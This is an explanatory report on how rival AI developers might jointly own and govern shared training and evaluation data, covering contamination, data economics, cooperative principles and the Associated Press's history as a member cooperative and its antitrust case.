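# Cooperative governance of shared training and evaluation data for AI

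## What would a shared data body hold, and who would own it?

Cooperative governance of shared data means that several organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) models jointly own, fund or draw on one body that makes, checks and keeps data for all of them. Models learn from some of this data, and developers use the rest to measure what a model can do. A developer can also make its own data, buy it or collect it from the web. Newspapers did something similar earlier when they set up news agencies that they owned together, above all the Associated Press. A few organisations already keep data for several AI developers. Any such organisation is a shared data body, whatever its legal form.

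### Training data, evaluation data and held-out sets

Training data is the examples from which a model learns. One example might be a worked solution showing how long a full 240-litre tank takes to empty when a pump removes 15 litres a minute and a pipe adds 3. The tank loses 15 − 3 = 12 litres a minute, so it empties in 240 ÷ 12 = 20 minutes. In training, software breaks this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each token better from the ones before. Whole books go through the same process. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes how software might cut a book of 400,000 words into about 50 chunks and feed them to the model out of order. If the first step of the tank solution were wrongly written as 15 + 3 = 18, the software would process it the same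 way and the model would learn the mistake.

Evaluation data consists of questions or tasks that developers use to measure a model, along with known answers or scoring rules. A medical item might read, "An adult who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache. Which is the safer painkiller, ibuprofen or paracetamol?" The checked answer is paracetamol, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The item also needs a scoring rule (one point for paracetamol, none for an answer that recommends both) and a record of who checked the answer, when, and against which guideline, since medical advice changes.

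A held-out set is evaluation data that its keeper withholds from developers so that nobody can train a model on it. One secret item might be a small payroll program that its author has deliberately written to pay overtime twice to anyone whose shift runs past midnight. The model is given the program and a fictional clerk's complaint, and asked to fix the fault. The keeper runs its own checks on the repaired program and tells the developer only whether it passed.

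Anyone could turn the payroll item into training data by publishing it with its repair. Turning it back into a test item is close to impossible, because a model that has trained on the answer may succeed by memory. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, a white paper from the think tank Open Future (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024), reports that audits of existing data sets have found leaks between training data and test data.

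High-quality data has correct content, a known origin, clear rights and a useful level of difficulty. Developers prize books partly because editing is a rough guide to correctness. Tarkowski and colleagues add that books often have fuller records of title, author and year than web pages do, which helps users judge where a claim came from. Knowing the origin of data also helps a data set's keepers tell human writing from machine-generated text, an ability that Tarkowski and Warso count as part of quality. Data is verified when someone accountable has checked its content and origin by a stated procedure.

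Even a careful collector may be unable to clear the rights to some books. A book published in the United States between 1929 and 1963 is out of copyright if nobody renewed the copyright, but renewal records are hard to access. Most books still in copyright are out of print or off the market, and no official register lists their copyright owners. Some developers used books without resolving these problems. Books3, a collection of more than 170,000 books that has served as training data, apparently came from a website with no authority to distribute all of them, and lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg cite it.

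Difficulty is easiest to define for tests. If a share *p* of the models under test solves an item, the number of pairs of models that the item distinguishes is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That is zero when every model succeeds or every model fails, and greatest when half succeed. As models improve, *p* approaches 1 and the item stops distinguishing them, so a collection of tests regularly needs new items. Training data also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a problem it already solves every time.

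### Why checked data is scarce when copies are free

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the owner can shut out people who do not pay. Private goods, such as bread, are both, and public goods, such as national defence, are neither. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, are rival but hard to keep people out of. Club goods, such as a film in a cinema, are excludable, but many people can use them at once.

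Data is nonrival, meaning many firms can use it at the same time. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) gives the examples of a person's location history, medical records and driving data. Ten developers can train on the tank problem, and it is as useful to the tenth as to the first. The keeper of a stock of such problems can make it a public good by putting it on an open website, or a club good by putting it behind a members' login.

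Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, divide a store of knowledge into ideas, the artifacts that express them (articles, databases, files) and the facilities that hold the artifacts. One person's use of an idea takes nothing from another's, but somebody has to build and maintain the facilities. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Copying a data set does not diminish it, but curating, documenting and hosting it, defending its licences and tracking its origin all draw on limited labour. For example, a physician who spends an hour on the painkiller question cannot spend that hour on another.

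Books give an idea of the cost. Google spent an estimated $400 million over roughly a decade to scan about 25 million of them, or some $16 a book. Even a digital book needs more work before it can be used for training. Tarkowski and colleagues describe how the makers of the Pile, a large text collection, had to modify existing conversion software to preserve chapter structure and convert tables correctly.

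Shared data gets worse over time if it is neglected. Hess and Ostrom class a lack of quality control as a kind of pollution, and Garrido-Merchán notes that a benchmark (a standard test that many developers use) becomes contaminated if nobody maintains it. Secret tests are also the only part of the store that copying harms, because a copy that reaches a training set spoils the item for everyone who relies on the scores.

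### Who could own the store

Ownership of a data store is a bundle of rights, and different parties can hold different ones. Hess and Ostrom name seven. In a shared data body they might look like this:

- access: a developer may run its model against the tests;
- contribution: a hospital may add questions;
- extraction: a developer may download the worked solutions;
- removal: the hospital may take its own questions back;
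- management: a committee may rewrite items and set rules for their use;
- exclusion: a board may decide who gets the rights above;
- alienation: the board may sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

A developer could hold extraction rights over the training data and only access rights over the held-out set. People usually use "owner" to mean whoever holds the management, exclusion and alienation rights.

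Developers could hold those rights as members. They know what data they need and have the money to pay for it, but they would also control the tests used to grade their own products. If the people who supply the data (authors, physicians, programmers, patients) were the owners, they would look after pay and consent and deal with developers as customers. Trustees would owe a legal duty to whichever beneficiaries the founding document named. A charity would have a fixed public purpose but would constantly need grants. A state could fund the body from taxes and write the rules into law, though foreign developers might hesitate to submit unreleased models to its tests.

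Four forms of organisation come up often in this debate. A member cooperative is owned and governed by its users, who benefit from it and each pay a share of its costs, called an assessment. A data trust puts data under trustees who owe a legal duty to stated beneficiaries. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) cites the Mayo Clinic, an American medical institution that set up a trust for patient data from its clinical care, education and research. A consortium is an association of organisations that pay dues for joint work but keep their separate businesses. A commons is a resource that a community manages under rules it makes itself.

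A commons is a way of governing a resource, so it still needs a legal form. Garrido-Merchán lists trusts, cooperatives, foundations, public agencies and plain licences among the candidates. Writers on AI data also use the word more loosely. Tarkowski and colleagues, for example, use it for a resource that is broadly shared and accessible, and expressly leave the form of governance open. Under the first, stricter definition, a data set that anyone may download but only its publisher may alter is open but is not a commons. A commons can also restrict access. Tarkowski and Warso give the example of HathiTrust, which lets researchers analyse library collections but does not open them for ordinary reading.

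| Form | Who owns | Who votes | Who pays | Who may take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member cooperative | The members, jointly | Members, usually one vote each | Members, through capital and assessments | Members; outsiders on terms the members set |
| Commons | The community, or a host acting for it | The people whom the rules affect | Users, in money or work, often with grants | Whoever the community's rules admit |
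| Data trust | Trustees, for the beneficiaries | Trustees, within the trust deed | Founders, or users through fees | Whoever the deed allows |
| Consortium | Whoever the members' agreement names | Member organisations | Members, through dues | Members, and others if the agreement says so |
| Charity | The charity itself | Its board | Donors and grant-makers | Whoever its purpose serves |
| State body | The state | Officials, under law | Taxpayers | Whoever the law admits |

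Real organisations mix these rows. A cooperative can take grants, and a consortium can publish everything it makes.

### The cooperative principles

The International Cooperative Alliance, the worldwide federation of cooperatives, sets the standard definition of a cooperative. Its *Cooperative identity, values & principles* describes a voluntary and autonomous association of persons who meet common needs through an enterprise they jointly own and democratically control. Companies are legal persons, so AI developers could form a cooperative. The Alliance adopted seven principles in 1995. Membership is voluntary and open to anyone who can use the services and accepts the responsibilities. Members control the organisation democratically. They contribute capital fairly and put any surplus back into the cooperative, share it in proportion to their dealings with the cooperative, or use it for other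 purposes they approve. The cooperative keeps its autonomy when it deals with governments or raises outside capital. It educates its members and informs the public, works with other cooperatives, and shows concern for its community.

Two of these would chafe in a cooperative of AI developers. Open membership leaves little room for exclusivity, meaning a rule or contract that gives data to some users and denies it to their competitors. And one member, one vote, the rule for cooperatives whose members join directly, would give a start-up of ten people the same say as a company that spends billions. A discussion draft from June 2026, the International Cooperative Alliance's *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), is more flexible on both counts. It would allow restrictions on membership that are reasonable and related to the cooperative's purpose, and would let cooperatives with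 distinct classes of members choose another suitable democratic basis for voting. It is only a draft. The Alliance's general assembly agreed in 2024 to convene a World Cooperative Congress to consider possible changes, as the International Cooperative Alliance explains in *Where did it all start?*

Most writing on data cooperatives concerns individuals rather than AI developers. Mendonça and colleagues define a data cooperative as an organisation in which individuals contribute their own data, control its use together and share the benefits, while each keeps ownership of their data. Garrido-Merchán finds the same focus across the literature on data governance, most of which predates today's general-purpose models and deals with personal data. Patients who pool their records want to limit how companies use them and charge for that use, whereas developers who pool worked solutions are themselves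 companies that want more data at lower cost.

Mendonça and colleagues prefer to call the cooperative a steward of the data rather than its owner, because ownership implies a right to exclude others, which they think fits badly with collaboration. But a developers' cooperative that keeps secret tests needs the power to exclude. Having developers as members also changes whose interests the cooperative serves. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) says a cooperative's main purpose is to serve its members' interests. The authors and physicians whose work makes up the data would be suppliers rather than members, with no claim to the same loyalty unless the rules gave them seats.

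### Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, a pasture without rules. She compared irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had kept going for a long time with others that had failed. The successful ones had no specific rule in common, but they shared broader features, which Ostrom published in 1990 as eight design principles.

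1. The boundaries of the resource and of its users are clear. A register lists every item in the store, and a roll names every developer that may download from it.
2. Rules for taking fit local conditions and match rules for contributing. A developer that takes half of the year's new medical questions pays about half the cost of checking them, or lends its own physicians.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. Members vote on whether to retire a test that nearly every model now passes.
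4. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. An auditor whom the members appoint searches their training data for copies of held-out items.
5. Sanctions start small and grow. A member that fails to log a download gets a warning, a member that trains on a secret item loses its published scores, and a repeat offender loses its membership.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. When a developer contests the answer to the painkiller question, a panel of physicians rules within a week.
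7. Governments let users organise. Competition authorities accept that rivals may run the body together.
8. Larger systems work in nested layers. Separate groups check the mathematics, medicine and programming items, and a central board sets the budget and the common format.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies and found good empirical support for the principles, though they reworded several. Those studies concern natural resources such as forests and fisheries, so for data the principles are more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict success. Hess and Ostrom were surprised by how well strangers cooperate on open-source software, often without ever meeting. They also report that small groups with shared aims are more likely to sustain a commons, and that diverse interests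 make a large resource much harder to maintain. There are few leading AI developers, which should help them cooperate, but they sell competing products, and each gains when the others' models fall behind.

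## Why would rival developers share data?

Developers can already get checked data without a shared body. In 2026 they make it in-house, buy it from firms that hire experts, or license it from publishers, and each company usually does so on its own.

### Making data and buying it

Much of the money goes to tasks for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. If the keeper of the faulty payroll program sold it for training, the program would become such a task, and the keeper's checks would be the grader. The model attempts each task inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping website.

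Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at developers and their suppliers. One founder told them that developers were doing substantially more of this work in-house. Developers that do so avoid paying the supplier's margin and keep their research plans confidential. In a field such as AI research, they already employ the experts. A company with a popular product, such as the coding-tool maker Cursor, can also turn its users' activity into tasks.

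Specialist firms sell much of the rest. Mercor, a three-year-old company with a network of more than five million experts, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports from financial documents that Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, that about 91% of it came from makers of AI foundation models, and that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 茄子 (2026) reports from the same documents, in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts and that its gross margin reached 33% in the second quarter. The Information also found that a competitor, Handshake, had raised its annualised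 revenue from AI training from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion.

Buyers and sellers of data rarely publish prices. Lee (2026) collected figures from news reports and company pages in *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives going rates in China.

| What the developer pays for | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of an expert's time | $75 to $200 or more | Lee |
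| One training task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A working copy of a website | About $20,000, or some $300,000 for a complex product such as Slack | Barber and Denain |
| One record of a user's behaviour, China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) | Huxiu |
| One record of a whole piece of office work, China | About 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) | Huxiu |
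| Reddit posts, for Google | $60 million a year | Lee |
| News Corp journalism, for OpenAI | Up to $250 million over five years | Lee |

Estimates of total spending are rougher still. *Feeding the machine* cites investors and industry insiders who estimate more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. For China, Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts the budget for the most advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms alone, though that figure covers a broader category of work.

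These sums are large for the suppliers but modest for the biggest buyers. Barber and Denain compare them with the $19 billion or so that OpenAI was on course to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. They also cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, more than most tasks cost to buy. A bad task wastes that computing as well, so a developer has more reason to look for sound tasks than for cheap ones. Better checking may therefore do more than lower prices to attract the richest developers to a shared body.

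### One news agency, three licences

Developers license published material. The Associated Press (AP) agreed in 2023 to let OpenAI license its archive, and in January 2025 Google said that AP would supply a live news feed for its Gemini models. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, AP signed a deal with Anthropic. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, says that the deal covers polling data for election night and that the original report in Adweek does not mention election results or the archive. ifeng's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), citing the same report, says that the deal covers live election results. Neither company disclosed the price or the length of the contract.

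Three rival developers negotiated separately with the Associated Press (AP) for different parts of its news. AP gathers each fact once and sells it several times, and licensing already brings in most of its revenue. But each buyer pays for its own negotiation and has no public price to refer to.

Not every developer accepts that it needs a licence. In August 2026, media executives said that Anthropic still considered its use of publishers' content to be fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and had no plans for licensing deals. A developer that relies on fair use takes a legal risk. Anthropic settled with book authors and publishers in September 2025 for about $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, as Ehsan notes. OpenAI has signed around 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to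 publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

Publishers have responded by organising. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026. AP became its first American founding member in June, and by October more than 40 other organisations had joined, including the New York Times and The Economist. SPUR wants common terms and tools. For example, it has drafted a standard for tracking how AI systems use publishers' content, InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member* reports. It does not sell licences, and the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, notes that members remain free to make their own deals. AP made one with Anthropic five months after joining.

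Some publishers also want to sell jointly. The RSL Collective, whose roughly 1,500 members also include AP, plans a blanket licence that would give an AI company all its members' content for one price, but the licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it in 2026. Almost all of Denmark's news industry bargains through one organisation, which has granted search engines interim licences to show extracts from articles. It has no deal with OpenAI, which it sued in February 2026, and no Danish publisher has made a separate one. Publishers that bargain jointly can refuse consent as a group, but this gives them little leverage over an AI company that believes it doesn't need their consent.

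Developers have not formed a matching group of buyers. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that the ideal would be a collective approach on both sides. If a few large rivals bought jointly, they would have to comply with competition law.

### What sharing saves and what it gives away

Suppose five developers each commission 10,000 medical questions at $1,000 apiece, a price in the middle of the range that Barber and Denain report. Together they spend $50 million. One shared set would cost $10 million, plus almost nothing for each extra copy. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, on behalf of middle-sized countries that want a joint AI programme. Most data for advanced models is public, they write, but the most expensive kind, which experts label, is usually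 private, and each leading company pays for its own, whereas partners in a joint programme would share the cost.

Developers also duplicate the work of checking data. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now test the data they buy by comparing models trained with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. If five developers bought the same data, each would run the same test.

A developer that shares data gives up whatever lead the data would have given it. It also reveals its plans, because rivals can infer from an order for 10,000 tasks on insurance claims what its next model will be trained to do. Prices already reflect both concerns. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

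Developers at different stages also need different data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding the task when the success rate reached around 70%. If five developers shared data, a task that the weakest model never solved might be ideal for the middle one and too easy for the strongest. A shared store would therefore need tasks of widely varying difficulty, and each member would pay for some that it could not use.

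### When pooling beats going alone

The balance can be worked out in a simple case. A dataset costs 10 to make, in any unit of money. If five developers all have it, each gains 3. A developer that held it alone would gain *a*, which is larger than 3 because customers would prefer its model. If the five split the cost, each pays 10/5 = 2 and ends up 1 ahead, while a developer that goes alone ends up *a* − 10 ahead. Pooling is better for that developer when

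3 − 10/5 > *a* − 10,

so when *a* is below 11.

Over most of that range, *a* is below 10, so no developer would make the dataset alone and it would not exist without a pool. The pool replaces work that a developer would otherwise have done alone only when *a* is between 10 and 11. Above 11, a developer that could have the data to itself refuses to share, even when the group would gain more from sharing. If *a* is 12, for example, the lone holder gains 2, while the five developers would have gained a total of 5 by sharing.

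The example assumes for simplicity that the developers split the cost equally, but the other four could offer the reluctant developer better terms. They gain 3 each, so together they could pay up to 12, which covers the whole cost and leaves 2 for the fifth developer. The fifth would then have 3 + 2 = 5, and would prefer the pool until *a* reached 15. Few companies would want to pay a rival to accept free data, but charging the strongest member less has the same effect.

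The example also assumes that the other developers' choices stay fixed. If all five made their own versions, each would spend 10 to gain 3, for a net loss of 7. It also leaves out the cost of running the pool. Staff, lawyers and meetings that cost 5 in total would raise each share to 3 and leave no net gain. Real developers would gain unequal amounts, nobody knows *a* in advance, and some developers might become free riders, using the data without paying.

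A supplier can do the same job as a pool. If it sold the dataset to all five developers at cost, each would pay 2 and gain 1, just as in a cooperative. If it charged five times as much for exclusive use, a developer would pay the price of 10 only if *a* were above 11, the same threshold as before. Developers that buy non-exclusive data are therefore already sharing its cost through the supplier.

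A cooperative could save its members the supplier's margin. With a gross margin of 33%, like Mercor's, a supplier that spends 10 on experts has to collect about 14.9, or nearly 3 from each of five buyers, which leaves the buyers almost no gain. The full margin overstates the saving, because it also pays for managers and software that a cooperative would need. Mercor's work for its customers may also be too specific to resell.

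### Which data rivals would pool

Developers are most likely to share data that gives them little advantage when they keep it to themselves, such as safety tests. A private set of questions about whether a model will help someone make a poison wins few customers, and one developer's failure can damage trust in the others. Results are also easier to compare when developers use the same tests.

Reference facts such as voting deadlines are the same for every developer, and rivals can get them from the same public offices. *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (NewsRadio 630 WLAP, 2026) reports that before the 2026 midterms Anthropic got such facts for its Claude models from an outside organisation, Democracy Works.

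Low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text, are a harder case. Developers gain little advantage from holding such data alone, but they may not gain much from sharing it either. If each of the five developers gained 1 instead of 3, they would gain 5 together from a dataset that costs 10, so even a perfectly run pool would lose money. Someone else, such as a government or a charity, would have to pay the remaining 5.

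Clearing the rights to an archive is expensive because someone has to trace the owners, and every developer needs the same permissions. Rival drug companies have bought data together. In 2019, according to Lee, four of them paid about $120 million for nine months' priority access to genetic data from UK Biobank, a British store of volunteers' health data. They shared the cost and still got a temporary lead over everyone else. A data cooperative could do the same by giving members new material some months before outsiders.

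Companies will probably keep private any data that adds to a product's advantage. A coding-tool company, for example, is unlikely to share its record of how programmers accept or reject its suggestions, because that is the data its competitors would most like to have. Developers also team up with the makers of particular products, as Anthropic has with Benchling on biology workflows and OpenAI has with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. A shared data pool would weaken the reason for making these two-company deals.

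Developers' current behavior partly fits this prediction. Leading rivals are willing to share suppliers. Mercor serves several of them and hopes to add Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Scale AI, which had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, once sold to all the leading labs, but many left after Meta took a large stake in it, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. However, using the same supplier is very different from using the same data, and some of these suppliers' work is exclusive.

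Open sharing is easier to find among companies outside the leading group. In August 2025 Prime Intellect, an open-source AI company, opened a hub for environments and tests. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) describes the hub as a way to make them available beyond the handful of labs that could run them at scale. A company with little chance of leading the market has a low *a*, so it loses little by sharing.

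Developers also share public benchmarks, which nobody has a duty to maintain unless someone takes it on. OpenAI stopped using one of the best known, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, after a spot check of 138 of its tasks found real faults in 59.4%, Huxiu reports. None of the prices above is for safety tests or low-resource languages, so the prediction for those two rests on reasoning alone.

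### Data that its owners will not hand over

Developers might divide the cost of data that they can get, but Trask and Strahm argue in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* that most of the valuable data never reaches the market. The largest training set they found, for a Meta model, held about 180 terabytes of text. They estimate that the world's digitised data totals about 180 zettabytes, a billion times as much, including health records, financial transactions and readings from industrial sensors.

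One explanation for why organizations don't share data is the way it is sold. The seller hands over a copy and then cannot control who uses it, what they use it for, or who gets the next copy. Every buyer can also resell the data in competition with the seller. A hospital or bank that expects this keeps its records to itself.

The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because an hour of security video can take up more space than a thousand books and teach a language model far less. The point about control is stronger, and it helps explain why some data owners sell and others refuse. AP, News Corp and Reddit sell material they have already published, so selling it reveals little that was secret. Banks and law firms have not published theirs, and *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes how developers get around this by hiring the firms' former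 employees through Mercor. A former banker can rebuild a typical piece of analysis from memory, but that is slower than consulting the real files and raises questions about the banker's remaining obligations to the old employer.

Trask and Strahm propose attribution-based control, in which data owners decide which of a model's answers their data supports and users choose which sources contribute to the answers they receive. Developers could keep each owner's data in a separate part of the model that the owner can switch off, or leave the data in a database that the model consults as it answers. Owners could then earn a fee for each use, much as musicians earn royalties. Trask and Strahm say that the techniques exist but that nobody has yet combined them into one system, and they want the American government to fund the work.

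A shared data body could offer part of this sooner. It could keep a hospital's records on its own computers, run developers' models against them there, and release only the scores. That works for evaluation, but a model trained on the records keeps what it learned after the hospital withdraws them, so a right of removal covers only models that developers have not yet trained.

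## How did the Associated Press work as a cooperative?

The Associated Press (AP) had more than 1,200 member newspapers in 1942, when the US government sued it for restraining trade. Lawyers submitted its bylaws, bills and membership lists to the courts, so the case records show in unusual detail how members shared costs, contributed news and kept competitors out.

### From harbour boats to a national agency

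The telegraph made newspapers compete harder for fresh news in the 1840s, and some responded by gathering news jointly. According to Silberstein-Loeb's *Cooperation, Competition, and Regulation in the United States, 1893–1945* (2014), these associations stayed small and regional because telegraph lines reached few places and large groups were costly to organise. In New York, newspapers pooled money to hire boats that met arriving ships and collected their news. Le's *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts* (2024) traces AP's cooperative structure to that arrangement and dates the New York Associated Press, AP's earliest forerunner, to 1856.

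Publishers elsewhere resented New York's control. Joseph Medill of the Chicago Tribune helped form a Western Associated Press and called the New York association a monopoly "in the worst sense of the word", according to Blanchard (1987), in *The Associated Press Antitrust Suit*. In December 1892 a group of Midwestern publishers incorporated a new AP in Chicago. In 1895 the new AP calculated that running two competing associations needlessly cost American publishers $500,000 to $600,000 a year. By 1897 it had eliminated its potential rivals. Silberstein-Loeb attributes this to exclusivity rather than merger.

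After AP suspended a Chicago newspaper, the Inter-Ocean, for using a second news service, the Illinois Supreme Court held in 1900 that AP's rules restrained trade. The members wound up the Illinois company and started another in New York with the same name and members, under a state law meant for medical and alumni societies. AP's main competitors were United Press (UP), a commercial agency that the newspaper owner E. W. Scripps founded in 1907, and the International News Service, which the publisher William Randolph Hearst founded in 1910. AP operated under its New York bylaws, with amendments, until the US Supreme Court ruled against its admission rules in 1945.

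### How the members divided the bill

AP paid no dividends and covered its costs through assessments on its members. In 1942 it spent about $13 million, or roughly $10,400 per member. This paid for an organisation that no newspaper could have afforded alone, with 94 news bureaus in the United States, a staff of 5,394 and 290,000 miles of leased telegraph wire connecting 727 cities.

Judge Learned Hand's trial court opinion in *United States v. Associated Press* (1943) explains how AP decided what to charge each member. AP divided the country into areas, each made up of a city and its surroundings, generally out to ten miles, and charged each area in proportion to its population. Members in the same city and the same "field" (morning, evening or Sunday) split the charge equally, whatever their circulation. For example, if a city's morning charge were $12,000 a year, a lone morning member would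 pay all of it. If AP admitted a second morning paper, each would pay $6,000 and AP's income would stay the same.

Le adds that each member paid its own local wire costs and split the cost of its telegraph circuit with the other newspapers on it. AP adopted the formula in 1902 and kept it until 1951. Using the bills of 456 members in 1926, Le estimated that a newspaper in a town with 10% more people paid about 7% more, and that doubling the number of papers that shared a news bureau cut each one's bill by about a sixth. A newspaper from a new town therefore lowered its neighbours' costs, while a second one in the same city and field mostly split an existing bill with the first. The directors set the assessments, and members had no right to question the amounts.

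### What members owed and what they could not pass on

Every member had to print some AP news regularly and promptly send AP all the news of its district that was "spontaneous" in origin. A member could keep any story that came from its own "deliberate and individual enterprise". For example, it would have had to share news of a warehouse fire, but could have kept its reporter's three-month investigation of the owner's insurance claims.

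Members could fulfil the duty with little extra work, because their reporters already covered local events. The duty also extended AP's reach. More than 100,000 people gathered news for AP, counting the staffs of members and associated agencies. A member might have been tempted to free ride by printing the national report and cutting its own reporting. Le thinks the temptation was weak, because telegraphed news filled only about a quarter of a newspaper's editorial space and papers competed on the rest, but Le assumes this in the model and does not test it. By 1943 AP depended less on members' contributions, since it had built up its own network of reporters.

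Members could not give outsiders their own spontaneous news, or AP's news before it was published. AP could supply news only to its members. Hand considered these bans reasonable in themselves. News is worth most to whoever prints it first, so a member that shared a report early would destroy the value the others had paid for. The Supreme Court had already stopped a competitor from copying AP's fresh reports in 1918.

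According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the bans bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, and these papers together accounted for 83% of total circulation. A newspaper outside AP could not buy AP's report or the local news of any of those papers.

AP's directors could suspend a member or fine it $1,000, about a tenth of the average yearly cost per member. The members could expel a fellow member for any conduct they considered harmful to the association. These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but AP lacked the quick way to settle disputes that Ostrom also describes, and a member had no right to challenge a fine, a suspension or an expulsion.

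### Votes and bonds

In board elections, AP gave extra votes to members that owned its bonds, instead of following the cooperative rule of one member, one vote. Each regular member had one vote plus another for every $25 of bonds it owned, up to 40 extra votes. A newspaper with $1,000 of bonds therefore had 41 votes.

In 1942, 99 of the 1,247 members each owned at least $1,000 of bonds, and together they held more than half of all the bonds. Hand put their share of the votes at nearly 80%, which is probably too high. If the 99 had 41 votes each and the other 1,148 members had one each, the 99 would have held 4,059 of 5,207 votes, or 78%. But that calculation leaves out the votes the other members had from owning the remaining bonds.

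Bondholders controlled the board. Silberstein-Loeb (2012) notes in *Exclusivity and Cooperation in the Supply of News* that every candidate for director from 1937 to 1942 received far more votes from bonds than from memberships. In the mid-1920s Hearst had 445 bond votes, while the whole board had 365. Directors could serve any number of terms, and many of AP's earliest members had extra votes, which Blanchard thinks may have slowed reform.

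### Keeping competitors out

Silberstein-Loeb argues that newspaper publishers formed associations both to cut the cost of gathering news and to keep it from their competitors. AP's admission rules served the second purpose. The board could admit applicants that did not compete with any member, and they paid nothing to enter. Applicants that did compete with a member faced stricter rules, which AP relaxed over time.

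| Period | Who could object | What a competing applicant needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 to 1900, Illinois | Any member it would compete with | That member's consent |
| 1900 to 1942, New York | Members with a "right of protest" | The votes of four-fifths of all members, if a member protested |
| 1942 to 1945, New York | Members in the same city and field | A majority vote, a payment to its competitors and the surrender of exclusive rights to other news services, unless its competitors consented |

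According to Blanchard, 278 of the 603 original members in 1900 received protest rights, though Le counts 260. More than a hundred of these rights covered a radius of 60 miles, and one covered 150. AP narrowed the right to the same city and field in 1928, but by 1931 it had extended the right to everyone who had been a member for more than five years.

Very few applicants overcame a protest right. From 1900 to 1928 AP received 100 applications subject to one, and members admitted six. In all six cases the existing member did not publish in the applicant's city. From 1929 to 1941 AP received only four such applications, and all failed. The narrower rule partly explains the drop, but the earlier rejections may also have discouraged applicants.

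The case that ended this system began in Chicago. In 1941 Marshall Field III started a morning newspaper, the Chicago Sun, to compete with the Chicago Tribune, whose publisher, Robert McCormick, held AP's protest right. Complaints led the Justice Department to investigate. In April 1942 AP's members relaxed the admission rules but voted to keep the Sun out, and the government sued that summer.

Joining under the new rules was still expensive for a newspaper that would compete with existing members. It had to pay the members in its city and field 10% of all the regular assessments they had paid since October 1900, and at least three times their current yearly total. For a New York morning paper this came to $1,432,142.73, which implies that the city's morning members together were paying about $477,000 a year. After the government sued, AP dropped the minimum and the charge fell to $824,333.82.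 AP defended the charge as payment for a share of the assets that existing members had built up. Hand rejected this, because an applicant without competitors became an equal co-owner of the same assets for nothing.

### How exclusion helped a rival

Newspapers that AP shut out could still buy from UP or the International News Service. In September 1941, more than 600 American newspapers that bought from UP were not members of AP. Le, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked whether UP would have survived if AP had admitted those newspapers.

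Le built the data from the antitrust record, in which the agencies listed their newspaper clients and the dates they joined. Le combined these lists with a panel of American dailies with their circulation and prices, maps of the leased telegraph wires, AP's bills for 1926, the agencies' yearly spending, and letters between UP's owners. Nearly half of the places where UP had a client already had an AP member in the same field.

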